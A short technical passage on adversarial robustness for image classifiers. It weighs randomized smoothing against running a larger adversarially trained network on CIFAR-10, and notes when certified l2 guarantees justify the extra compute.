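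A designer with time for 100 smoothing passes through a small network could instead run a much larger adversarially trained network once, if the device has room to store it. On CIFAR-10, the larger network would probably be more accurate against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at the usual perturbation size. Smoothing is worth the extra passes when the designer needs a proven $\ell_2$ radius, and even then the server can usually compute the certificate while the device computes only the majority vote.
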